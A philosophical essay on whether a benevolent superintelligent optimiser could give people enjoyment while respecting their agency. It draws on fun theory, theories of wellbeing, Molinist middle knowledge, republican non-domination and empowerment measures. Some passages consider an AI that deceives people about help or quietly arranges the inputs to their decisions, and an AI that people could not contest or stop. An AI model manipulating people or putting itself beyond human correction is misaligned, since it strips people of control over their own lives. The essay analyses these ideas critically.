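# Can a benevolent optimiser give people enjoyment and still respect their agency?

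## The question and the terms it needs

A benevolent superintelligence could want people both to enjoy their lives and to direct those lives themselves. Philosophers, political theorists and people who work on AI have taken different approaches to whether it could fully achieve both aims, and they do not always mean the same things by the same words.

Suppose a woman runs a small restaurant. An agent far cleverer than she is could guarantee that she enjoys every day by managing the fish delivery, the weather, her guests' moods and how her knees feel. She likes enjoyable days, but she also wants to make them good herself, with the menu she wrote and the cook she took a chance on.

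If the day is guaranteed to be delightful whatever she does, then nothing she does makes it delightful. She could burn the soup or stay in bed, and the day would still be delightful. Her work can make the difference only if she could have done something that led to a worse day, and in that case the guarantee doesn't cover everything she might do.

Giving her delight and respecting her agency conflict less than they first seem to. The agent might fix only the amount of delight and let her decide the rest, such as whether to spend a delightful day at the stove or by the sea. And even if the agent leaves worse days possible, they may never happen if she knows how to run her kitchen. Most of the dispute is about how far these possibilities let the agent do both.

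A *benevolent optimiser* is a superintelligent agent that steers the world towards what is good for people. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field that matters. The term "optimiser" follows *Free to Optimize* (2009), where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimisation as the ability to squeeze the future into the regions one prefers. According to the essay *On visions of a good future for humanity*, such a system could take control of every key decision about the course of civilisation, and of each person's fate. The definition assumes that the optimiser is benevolent, and whether anyone could build one is a separate problem.

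Human helpers rarely raise the difficulty so sharply. As Yudkowsky points out, a friend or parent will not have exploited every link between action and outcome that a person could have used for herself, so some remain for her to use, whereas an optimiser might leave her none.

*Agency* is a person's ability to steer her own future, so that what happens depends on what she chooses. Dependence alone is too little. A lever that changes tomorrow in ways its owner can't foresee gives her influence without any steering, and Yudkowsky's description of living by one's own strength includes being able to grasp some of the relation between actions and consequences. (Only some of it. Nobody steers perfectly.)

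*Enjoyment* is felt pleasure, interest or satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes a long-standing difficulty in defining pleasure. Jeremy Bentham tended to treat it as a kind of sensation that varies in intensity and duration, but eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no obvious feeling in common. One solution is to count any experience that a person wants to continue, which would include a dive into a deep and narrow cave. A broad definition suits this question because the restaurant owner also enjoys being absorbed in a hard evening's service, and an optimiser that gave her only ease would leave out that enjoyment.

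### Enjoyment, wellbeing and the place of agency

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is ultimately good for a person, and enjoyment is only one candidate. They usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, and an optimiser would have different reasons to care about agency under each.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, agency matters only through its effect on how life feels, so a convincing illusion of agency would do as well. Hedonists still have a practical reason to let people stay busy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "paradox of hedonism", in which someone who consciously tries to maximise her own pleasure can't lose herself in the reading or games that supply it. A hedonist optimiser might therefore let the woman run her restaurant, but only because that pleases her most.

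Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. If a person wants to make the day good and merely believes that she did, her desire is unmet. The simplest version of the theory adds up all satisfied desires and counts more as always better. Derek Parfit objected that this version would favour addicting people to a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, provided they had a free and unlimited supply. An optimiser could raise its score the same way, by creating desires that it can easily satisfy. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole would prevent this, and the desire to direct one's own life seems to be one of them.

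Objective-list theorists hold that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people. Some include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. That would give an optimiser reason to protect agency even in someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. Critics find this élitist. On a hybrid view, the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them, so she could decline autonomy.

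The usual test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone whatever experiences she valued most for the rest of her life without her knowing that she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way. Many readers agree with him, and if they are right, an optimiser can't fulfil its duties just by making people feel that they direct their own lives. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one example. Hedonists can reply that the intuition against plugging in is useful to have, since people who value activities for their own sake probably end up with more pleasure.

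Agency might also constrain the optimiser without being part of wellbeing. One can consistently hold that the woman would be better off if someone managed her life and that nobody may manage it. J. S. Mill's position is close to this on some interpretations. An optimiser that held this view would treat her agency as a limit on how it may do good, whatever it thought her good consisted in.

### What "respecting agency" can mean

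On the least demanding reading, an optimiser respects agency if it never overrides a choice. If the owner wants to close on Mondays, it lets her. This is close to what political philosophers call negative liberty, under which a person is free so long as nobody prevents her from doing what she wants. An optimiser could meet that standard and still ensure that her choices make no difference, for example by arranging for Tuesday's takings to make up exactly what she lost by closing on Monday.

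A stronger demand is that outcomes keep depending on people's choices. The Tuesday arrangement fails it, and so does the helper in *Free to Optimize* who, when someone would otherwise miss a target by $250, gives them exactly that amount. An optimiser can also meet this demand while overriding a choice. If it stops the owner from stepping in front of a tram, it has overridden her once, but the rest of her life still depends on what she does.

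Republican political theorists (the name refers to a tradition of thought about freedom, not a party) object instead to domination. On Philip Pettit's account, which Sparrow applies to superintelligence, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. The capacity to interfere is enough, so an optimiser that never interfered with the restaurant, but could do so whenever it liked and with no appeal, would still dominate the owner.

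Only the demand for dependence gives a direct reason to expect that enjoyment will become uncertain or limited. If an optimiser merely refrains from overriding people, they lose enjoyment only when they choose something less enjoyable, as mountaineers and parents of small children sometimes do. If the objection is to unchecked power, making people's days less pleasant or less predictable doesn't address it, because the optimiser remains just as powerful.

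### Three claims

Someone who finds it plausible that giving people enjoyment conflicts with respecting their agency may make any of three further claims. The *chance claim* is that an optimiser which respects agency must leave enjoyment uncertain. The *limit claim* is that such an optimiser must leave people with less enjoyment than it could supply. The *likeness claim* is that a world run by such an optimiser would look like ours.

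An example with invented numbers shows how the chance claim differs from the limit claim. Each day's enjoyment is scored from 0 to 10. If the owner's days score between 8 and 10 depending on how the work goes, her enjoyment is high even though it is uncertain. If every day scores exactly 4, an optimiser that could have supplied more has limited her to a low level of enjoyment without leaving anything to chance.

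If the optimiser could have supplied a 10 every day, the high but varying days involve a small limit as well as chance, because every day below 10 is a loss. The limit disappears only if uncertainty is part of what people enjoy. Suppose that a day whose course a person knew in advance could never score above 7, while open days average 9 and nothing the optimiser could arrange would average more. The optimiser would then supply the most enjoyment by leaving things open, and the chance claim could be true while the limit claim was false. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) similarly advises that people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, so that each comes as a pleasant surprise. Whether people are built this way, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

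It also matters whether the owner or the optimiser is uncertain. The optimiser may foresee how the evening will go while the owner has no idea. She can still be surprised in that case, but it is harder to say whether she still has agency.

In a comment on the essay *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, a reader proposed a "soft cap" AI that would improve lives a great deal but stop short of maximum happiness, so that people could go on using their brains to improve their own lives and each other's. The proposal consists of a graph and a few sentences. It shows how an AI could be designed around the limit claim, but gives little reason to think the claim is true.

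The likeness claim is far stronger than the chance claim and the limit claim, and a person can accept those two and still reject it. Days that range between 8 and 10 could fit both and look nothing like a world with childhood leukaemia in it. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* describes roughly this sort of future, in which people face real decisions with real consequences and can screw up, but much of the senseless death has stopped and a brief lapse of judgement no longer brings horrific and irreversible punishment.

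Enjoyment in our world is uncertain and presumably falls well short of what a superintelligence could supply. Anyone who thinks an optimiser's world would have to look like ours must therefore accept that enjoyment there would be uncertain and limited too, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to agency. The idea that the two worlds must be alike resembles older arguments in theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good and powerful creator would permit evil.

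### Where the question came from

Much of the recent discussion goes back to fun theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living once technology could grant most wishes. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would need artificial danger to have fun. He later replaced that page with a series of essays, most of which the LessWrong wiki page *Fun Theory* dates to December 2008 and January 2009. The essays responded to the complaint, made by George Orwell and others, that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and to opponents of life extension who treated endless boredom as a decisive argument. In *Free to Optimize*, one of the series, Yudkowsky allows that only the result counts for some goals. Someone trying to cure cancer, for example, doesn't care who cures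 it. He thinks running one's own life is different, because people also care about how they reach the result. A skilful deception wouldn't satisfy them, since the wish is "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He presents this as a value that people have, and that an AI that cares about them must therefore respect. He does not try to derive it from anything deeper, so the essay offers little to persuade a reader who lacks the wish.

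### What could count as evidence

Nobody has lived under a benevolent optimiser, so all the evidence is indirect. Argument can establish whether one claim follows from another, for instance whether an agent takes away a choice by foreseeing it, but it can't establish how large an effect is. Estimating that requires a model, with figures for how strongly results depend on effort and how much people enjoy surprise. The estimates are only as reliable as those figures.

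Experiments and surveys can provide evidence about what people enjoy and, separately, what they want. If people in an experiment enjoy a result more when they have earned it, a hedonist has a reason to protect agency. A desire theorist has a reason to protect it if people in a survey would accept less enjoyment to stay in charge. Neither result would settle whether autonomy is good for someone who is indifferent to it. Systems already used to keep people entertained offer rougher evidence about how pursuing enjoyment affects choice, though they are not superintelligent and the companies that run them have motives besides benevolence.

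The main evidence for the likeness claim is who gets pleasure and pain in the world, how much of each they get, and whether concern for people's agency could explain the pattern.

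## Philosophical arguments about help, foresight and power

*Free to Optimize* begins with the question of why judges follow old decisions even when they know more than the judges who made them. Yudkowsky used to see this as reverence for the past, but he changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, which is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know in advance how a court will rule. On this view, judges keep one part of the world predictable so that everyone else can work on their own futures, rather than trying to perfect the world themselves. The rest of the essay is about how a superintelligence could take the same attitude to helping people.

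To help someone, as Yudkowsky defines it, is to push her future in roughly the direction in which she is already pushing it. He sees two dangers when the helper is much the stronger party. Help can be so strong that it removes the link between the good outcome and her own choices. She can also come to believe that help is so reliable that she stops using her own strength, even where it would still make a difference. His evidence for this loss of motivation comes from rich families. The heirs to a hundred-million-dollar trust fund have plenty left that they could do, but some of them no longer want anything enough to do it. (He adds that genes matter too, and that not every over-helped child shrivels.)

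A helper might try to keep people working by falsely telling them that no rescue is coming, then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky says this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two former chairs of the US central bank, but he accepts that a superintelligence might deceive people more successfully. He rejects the lie because people care about facts outside their own heads. Someone in love wants a partner who really has feelings, even if a puppet could fool her, and people likewise want to really steer their own lives.

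In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned this, asking how a person can be having more fun in one of two scenarios if her brain is in the same state in both. Yudkowsky answered that "fun" in fun theory means what is worth having, so identical brain states can contain different amounts of it. Ord thought this a strange name for a theory in which fun in the ordinary sense isn't what matters. A good deception can therefore leave enjoyment, as a feeling, intact, and the only harm is that the person's wish for agency isn't met.

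The lie also makes people worse at steering their own lives, because someone with false beliefs about when help will come misjudges what her actions will lead to. A restaurant owner who wrongly thinks one bad month would ruin her may turn down a risky new menu she would have loved to try.

### The $250 and the million

Yudkowsky illustrates the lost link between choice and outcome with an example about money. An AI studies a person and predicts that she will earn $999,750 if left alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she goes on to earn the rest as she would have anyway.

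Her work can be counted as bringing in 99.975 per cent of the money or as making no difference. If she had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the full million.

A defender of the first count can reply that the AI hands over $250 and leaves, so she ends up with $250 if she then stops working. Yudkowsky has the other side answer with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. "One-boxers" take only the closed box, because they reason that the predictor's earlier action depended on what they would now decide. Someone who reasons this way about the $250 won't treat the gift as fixed when she imagines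 working less, because the gift would have been larger if she had decided to be idle.

Suppose a different AI gives everyone in her position $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn what she can. The table shows what she ends up with under each kind of help, assuming the first AI always forecasts correctly. The $999,750 row comes from Yudkowsky's example, and the other rows extend it.

| Her own earnings | Top-up help to at least $1,000,000 | Flat help of $1,000,000 |
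|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If she earns *e*, top-up help leaves her with whichever is larger, *e* or $1,000,000, and flat help leaves her with *e* + $1,000,000. Below the target, an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to the top-up result. It always adds a dollar to the flat result. The flat gift is 4,000 times the size of the $250, yet Yudkowsky concludes that the AI behind it "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less". (Empowerment, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, would make such comparisons more exact.)

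The bottom row of the table shows that a person who was going to earn more than a million still controls her own income, because the first AI only sets a minimum. The dialogue does not discuss this. A guarantee stops choices from making a difference only among results that would have fallen below the guaranteed level. A guarantee against misery would therefore leave people a great deal to decide, while a guarantee of the highest possible enjoyment would leave them no control over how much enjoyment they get.

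In a variation of the example, the second AI gives her the million dollars because it wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She receives the same gift, does the same work and ends up with the same sum. Yudkowsky still thinks that she has lost her influence over the result, because if she had been about to earn $1,200,000, the AI would have given her only $799,750. His imagined critic objects that her preferences now depend on the details of a machine's reasoning. Yudkowsky returns to his point that people care how they reach a result, and adds that an AI which wasn't aiming at a target probably wouldn't have picked the figure of $250.

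One commenter said more simply that what matters is how the AI would have acted if she had worked more or less hard. Another added that the outcomes should differ in proportion to how much her actions differed. This seems right, and it makes the case much less puzzling, since she no longer has to care about the machine's thoughts for their own sake. A third commenter asked instead how much she would have made without the AI, which puts its contribution at $250. That is a sensible measure of how much help she got, but not of how much control she had.

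Flat help solves the problem of the missing link but may leave the problem of motivation as bad as ever. A trust fund, for example, is flat help. An heir with a hundred million dollars still adds to her bank balance by working, but another dollar hardly changes her life, so her enjoyment may depend very little on her work.

### Rules in place of gifts

Yudkowsky's own proposal is to give people a world that runs on better rules, rather than gifts to individuals. The rules would be stable and understandable enough for people to exploit together, and the optimiser would otherwise stay out of their lives. If anything in the world resembled a god, he writes, people would pray to it. But they don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they understand how gravity works and know that it doesn't adapt itself to anyone's needs, so they learn to use it. He doesn't claim that this is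 the best form of help, only that any alternative ought to be at least as good, unless his proposal has some terrible flaw he has missed.

He doesn't say what the improved rules would be. One commenter suggested preventing the worst harms, such as accidental death, illness, unwanted suffering and asteroid strikes, and then leaving people to have fun. Another, who compared the idea with unemployment benefit, would much rather have a fixed rule that pays a set number of dollars a week for a set number of weeks than an official who decides how much he deserves, or whether the money would only encourage him to laze around the house. A third mentioned an unconditional income for everyone, which would make the same help for each person part of the rules.

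Fixed rules sometimes give the wrong answer. One commenter gives the example of a good person who drives negligently and injures a loathsome person who was driving carefully. The good person legally has to pay, and judges have to enforce that even when they would rather not. An optimiser committed to stable rules would be in this position constantly. It would see cases where a small exception would spare somebody a wretched year, but it would have to refuse, because if it made many such exceptions, people would go back to praying. This is probably the clearest way to get from Yudkowsky's essay to the limit claim, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

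Another worry from the comments is that useful rules may be too complicated to understand. Gravity acts on mass, but a rule against accidental death would have to refer to people and accidents. Something intelligent might have to apply it, and people would then be living in a world run by an alien mind, though a friendly one. One reply was that a rule can be complex to a physicist but simple to a citizen. People can predict a judge because the judge thinks in similar ways, so the judge's rules seem simple to them, even though those rules are far longer than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Another reply was that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and that anything that understands people could aim for rules they can follow.

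These replies deal with writing the rules, but applying them is harder. Somebody has to decide whether a particular death was an accident, and if only the optimiser can do that reliably, it must again judge individual lives. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems fail his test because nobody can know all the regulations, and one commenter argued that a legal system has to choose between being unambiguous and being understandable to an ordinary person. A superintelligence might find rules that are both, but nobody in the discussion shows that such rules exist.

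Some readers objected even to good rules. One wondered whether the AI would remain "the determiner" of what people do unless the world were simple enough for people to optimise it better than the AI could. Another wanted "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme the AI had invented. These objections become much more serious if the AI can predict what everyone will do under each set of rules.

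### From agency to less enjoyment, premise by premise

Yudkowsky never sets out an argument for the chance claim or the limit claim. The best one that his materials allow goes roughly like this:

1. An optimiser respects a person's agency only if what happens to her depends on what she chooses.
2. How much she enjoys her life is one of the things that must depend on her choices.
3. If her enjoyment depends on her choices, some choice open to her leads to less enjoyment than another.
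4. People sometimes make the less enjoyable choice, by mistake or for the sake of something else.
5. If the optimiser made up the loss every time, it would be giving top-up help, and her enjoyment would no longer depend on her choices.
6. So an optimiser that respects agency must sometimes leave people with less enjoyment than it could supply.
7. People can't know in advance when they will lose out in this way, so their enjoyment is also uncertain.

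Line 6 is the limit claim and line 7 is the chance claim. Premises 3 and 5 are more or less true by definition. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

Premise 2 is too strong. People can enjoy a warm bath that someone else ran and laugh at a joke that someone else wrote. An optimiser could guarantee a steady supply of such pleasures and leave a person in charge of everything else. The premise seems true only of the enjoyment people take in having brought something about, which no helper can supply by doing the thing for them. Philosophy can't settle how large a share of human enjoyment that is.

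The sixth line also doesn't specify how large the loss has to be. Dependence requires that outcomes differ, and flat help can raise all of them by the same amount. Suppose that, without help, a good evening in the restaurant scores 7 out of 10 for enjoyment and a bad one scores 3. Help worth 3 points raises these to 10 and 6. The owner's work in the kitchen still makes a difference of 4 points, and the worst evening is now nearly as good as the best used to be. An optimiser could keep adding money like this for ever, but enjoyment may have a maximum. If the maximum is 10, help worth 5 points would produce evenings of 10 and 8, halving the difference her work makes, and help worth 7 points would make every evening a 10. If human enjoyment does have a maximum, the two aims conflict only near it, and they might not conflict even there if the optimiser could raise it.

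The step to the seventh line confuses choice with luck. Whether a lamp is on can depend entirely on whether someone presses the switch, with no uncertainty involved. Luck weakens the dependence that the first premise requires, so a chess player has more influence over her result than a roulette player has over hers. Yudkowsky wants rules that people can understand so that they can foresee the effects of their actions. Someone guided only by agency would reduce the role of luck in the world.

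Some uncertainty would still remain, because other people have agency too. If the optimiser leaves the guests free to eat elsewhere and the cook free to quit, the owner can't be sure how an evening will go, however well she understands the rules. The optimiser could make her evenings certain only by controlling what the guests and the cook do. This argument supports the chance claim better than anything in the money example, which involves one person and one AI. It doesn't apply to people who live in isolation, and it applies only weakly to pleasures that people can have alone.

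Consent raises another problem for the first premise. If the owner asked the optimiser to guarantee her a delightful August, she would be steering her life by asking, and it would be rather perverse to refuse her for the sake of her agency. One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted something similar, the freedom to drop out of the game now and then and rest in an easier habitat, because people who find the game too painful will despair. Consent that she can withdraw in September seems harmless. A request for lifelong, irrevocable delight is more difficult, because she would use her agency once and then lose it, at least over her enjoyment. Any consent also loses its force if the optimiser arranged for her to give it.

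Premise 4 describes people as they are, and an optimiser might be able to change them. Yudkowsky considers altering people so that they don't slacken when they expect help. More radically, the optimiser could give someone such good judgement about what she will enjoy that, although worse evenings remained open to her, she would never choose one except on purpose. Yudkowsky tries to think of changes to the environment before changes to people, and although he doesn't want to stay the same person for ever, he would want to improve gradually. That is a reason to go slowly, but a person whose judgement improved at her own request, by stages she understood, would probably have more agency than before.

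Better judgement still wouldn't prevent every loss of enjoyment, because premise 4 also covers people who knowingly give up enjoyment for something else. A mother who sits up all night with a feverish child, for example, isn't making a mistake. An optimiser could cure the fever, but as long as people want things other than enjoyment and sometimes have to choose between them, they will sometimes choose less enjoyment.

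### An optimiser that knows what everyone will do

One objection to premise 4 does not require the optimiser to change people. If it could predict every decision, it might place each person only in situations in which she would make the more enjoyable choice. She would never face a temptation she would give in to. She would make no bad decisions, so nobody would need to override her or make up for her mistakes with gifts.

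Theologians have argued about this arrangement for centuries. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, wanted to show that God could govern the world through truly free human decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains how he divided God's knowledge into three parts. Natural knowledge covers necessary truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and everything that is possible. Free knowledge covers what actually exists because God chose to create it. Middle knowledge comes between them and covers what each free person would do in each situation. John Laing, who wrote the article, uses his own marriage as an example. Before creating anything, God knew whether Stefana would accept if John proposed. Her answer was not a necessary truth, and God didn't decide it.

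God can use that knowledge to bring about a free action by arranging circumstances in which the person would freely choose it. Followers of Molina call this "weak actualisation", in contrast to causing the action directly. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann, 2024) describes the result as full providential control over free and undetermined actions. The control has limits, because God doesn't choose the truths about what people would freely do, which Bergmann calls "the hand that God was dealt". If there are no circumstances in which Stefana would freely refuse, God can't bring about her free refusal.

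Critics of religion can turn the doctrine against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Providence* point out that a God who knows what everyone would freely do should, it seems, have been able to create free creatures who never sinned, as J. L. Mackie argued in 1955. If sin is replaced with miserable choices, Mackie's argument becomes an objection to the limit claim. An optimiser with enough foresight could secure both agency and full enjoyment, provided that what people would freely choose allowed it.

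The comparison is only partly right. Molina held that nothing causes or necessitates a free action, and Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, describes middle knowledge as infallible certainty about what every possible free creature would do in any possible situation. Many objections to Molina concern whether there could be truths about what free creatures would do, and what would make them true. These objections don't apply to a superintelligence, which needs only a good model of a person's brain and surroundings and can forecast very accurately without being infallible. The objections that still apply concern how the knowledge affects the people it is about.

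One of these comes very close to the chance claim. Some critics hold that people can be truly free only if God takes a risk, and that middle knowledge removes the risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common reply is that this begs the question by assuming that foreknowledge and freedom can't go together. The reply seems fair. If the restaurant owner does exactly what she would have done without the prediction, it is hard to see how the prediction made her less free. She can be uncertain, and steer, even while the optimiser is completely certain.

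Another objection is that a God who uses middle knowledge in this way is a manipulator. *On Molinism and Manipulation* discusses several arguments by analogy for this view. The objection concerns what God does with the knowledge. Knowing that a friend can't resist cake does nothing to her, but using that knowledge to get her to sign a contract manipulates her.

Writers on AI have had much the same argument, apparently without reference to Molina. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that neither foresight nor control over a person's physical circumstances takes away her agency. Physics carries out every detail of what people do, and they still make decisions. On this account, agency requires a person to influence her actions, and she doesn't lose that influence just because something else can predict them or carries them out for her. The essay compares her to a computer program,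 whose code any machine must follow in order to run it.

Events can change a person but not a program, so the same person might go in very different directions. The essay therefore defines her agency by all the lives she might lead under different influences, except those in which something rewrites her mind. What she decides in the remaining lives counts as what she would legitimately decide. An earlier essay on the same theme, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, considers an AI that shows someone a formal proof of what she is about to do. She can read the proof and do the opposite, which would mean it was never valid. Such proofs could control only someone who had a policy of obeying them.

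Commenters on the earlier essay found its weak spot, which is that an AI aiming for a certain result has no reason to show anyone a proof. It can work out which circumstances would produce the result and arrange them. One reader compared this to a cook boiling a kettle, who controls whether the water boils without directing the individual molecules. Another granted that the person's decisions would formally still be her own, but thought this was worth little because somebody else would have settled in advance which goals they served. His example was an AI that helps him find a wife by having a robotaxi bump his car when he and a suitable stranger are both in the right frame of mind. He regarded this as help, if it is done skilfully, and as a more elaborate version of a friend's seating plan.

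The essay answers that under strong enough manipulation the person is no longer there, so the resulting decision isn't hers. This protects the definition but concedes that people keep their agency under a superintelligence only if it refrains from a certain kind of influence, and someone has to say which kind. A small, constant influence is the hardest to classify. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes an AI that judges it very slightly better for someone to sip her water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, arranges the inputs to her decision accordingly, and does the same with everything else that happens. The paper calls this a total loss of human control, though not necessarily of human agency. It is hard to agree that she keeps her agency in the sense that matters here. If the optimiser adjusts the inputs until she does what it has already selected, then what happens depends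 on its selection, and if she had been inclined differently, it would only have arranged different inputs.

We can apply the test from the money example again by asking what the AI would have done if the person had been going to choose differently. Foresight alone passes this test, but constantly arranging inputs fails it for the same reason as the AI that aims for a total of exactly $1,999,750.

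Whether help through general rules respects people's agency depends on why the rules were chosen. A human parliament that lowers a speed limit doesn't know which drivers it will save, but a superintelligence might. It could compare thousands of sets of simple, stable rules, forecast every life under each set, and bring in the one whose lives it liked best. If it chose rules to produce one particular life for the restaurant owner, she would be in the same position as the woman with the exact total. If it chose them because they work well for people in general, it would have brought in the same rules whatever she was going to do, and her decisions under them would count in full. When several billion people live by the same rules, a change in one person's plans will almost never alter which rules work best.

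An optimiser could make sure of this by choosing rules without consulting forecasts of individual lives. It would then give up the chance to find other rules that would have led particular people to happier lives. This reasoning is a further argument for the limit claim, and for a version of the chance claim on which the optimiser itself doesn't know how things will turn out. But the optimiser couldn't be wholly ignorant, because judging one set of rules better than another requires knowing a good deal about what people will do.

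*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an optimiser could include non-coercion among its aims, and could leave enough problems unsolved that people still have meaningful challenges. This is quite possible, but people's agency would then depend on the optimiser continuing to want them to have it.

### Could anyone stop it?

Sparrow thinks that this dependence on the optimiser's goodwill is domination, however kind the optimiser is. On the republican view, power over people is compatible with their liberty only if they can contest its use and stop it if they remain unconvinced. On this view, the final check on any government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Most writing on superintelligence assumes that people could do none of this to a superintelligent machine.

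Sparrow argues that an optimiser's never wanting to harm people would not be enough to make them free. If it could destroy them whenever it wanted to, they would survive only because it didn't want to. To be free, they would need a machine that could not act against them, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would count as an agent. He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and argues that nobody could pass it with a superintelligence. People would have an incentive to pander to the machine, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying how it might react. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong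 reason to halt the research, although he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates the case as an argument with three premises:

1. Freedom is something that people should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to live without a dominator.
3. Anyone who should want to live without a dominator should want there to be no superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.

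It follows that people should want there to be no such AI. Luck concentrates on the third premise and tests it by putting God in the AI's place. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would like God to exist. If God differs from the AI in some relevant way, they can accept Sparrow's argument about machines and keep their hope. Luck goes through the reasons and finds that they all apply to God too. God's goodness doesn't give people control over what God does, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. A machine with built-in limits might not be an agent, but a perfectly good God can't form immoral desires either, and people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent.

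The third premise therefore passes the test, and Luck revises the first. He imagines a future in which endless luxury has corrupted humanity. To protect its comforts, humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, its own superintelligent AI. In one version, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates people. He infers that we should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while there is still someone who would interfere when it was right to. He supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because children would lose more than they gained if nobody had it. The right kind of dominator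 would still weigh the harm done by interfering, so it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding a little too harshly.

Only people who want God to exist will find the appeal to God persuasive, and a consistent republican could answer that they shouldn't want this. The example of the aliens is persuasive to more people, but it is about harm to others. Most people already accept that somebody may stop an attack on the innocent. It doesn't follow that they should accept a master who makes their own evenings more enjoyable, which is the kind of domination at issue with an optimiser that aims to give people good lives. Luck also accepts that the AI would dominate people, and disputes only that this is always bad. He isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

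Making help rule-based isn't enough to answer Sparrow's argument, which concerns what the optimiser is able to do, however little it does. If it wrote the rules and could rewrite them without asking anyone, the restaurant owner would run her business by its permission, just as she would if it visited her kitchen every day. Stable rules would soften some of the effects Sparrow describes, but only while people trusted the rules to last. People could then make plans, and they would have little reason to flatter something that makes no exceptions, which was also Yudkowsky's point about gravity and prayer.

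The optimiser could escape the argument completely only by losing its power to interfere. It might make the rules impossible for anyone to change, including itself, and then shut itself down. The rules would then be like gravity, which constrains people without dominating them because it isn't an agent. But people would have had no say in the rules when they were introduced, and any mistake in them would be permanent.

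Alternatively, people could keep the right to change the rules, and the optimiser would apply whatever they chose. This comes closer to what Pettit asks of a state. But the right might be useless against a system that could outwit any attempt to enforce it, or arrange the circumstances in which people vote.

People would lose some enjoyment under both arrangements. An optimiser that can't interfere can't rescue anyone when a rule turns out badly, and voters who control the rules will sometimes choose worse ones than the optimiser would have. This argument for the limit claim doesn't rely on the premise that enjoyment must depend on choice. It should persuade only people who share Sparrow's view that freedom from a benevolent master is worth some lost enjoyment.

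## Mathematical models of agency and enjoyment

Anyone who thinks that people's choices should make a difference still has to say how large that difference should be and how much enjoyment would be lost by preserving it. This requires measuring both people's influence and their enjoyment. Computer scientists have worked on measuring influence, and economists and neuroscientists have worked on measuring enjoyment.

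### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any creature would benefit from having more of. Bacteria benefit from more sugar, chimpanzees from higher social status and people from more money. The paper suggests that each of these helps by widening the creature's range of options. Counting the actions a creature can perform is not enough to measure this range, because several actions may lead to the same result and a single action may lead to several results.

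Their solution comes from the theory of communication, in which engineers calculate how much information a telephone line can carry. If the line is the world, the agent's actions are the message at one end, and what the agent later senses is the message that arrives at the other. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this line, or channel:

Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

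A is the agent's action, or series of actions, and S is what it senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about the result without knowing the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. Their difference is the uncertainty that knowing the action removes. The maximum covers every way the agent might mix its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it. The unit is the bit, the amount of influence in one free choice between two results.

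Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that when chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. They describe an agent in a maze that can step north, south, east or west or stay where it is. Over five moves it has 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but on an open floor these end in only 61 different squares. Its empowerment there is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, and walls reduce it.

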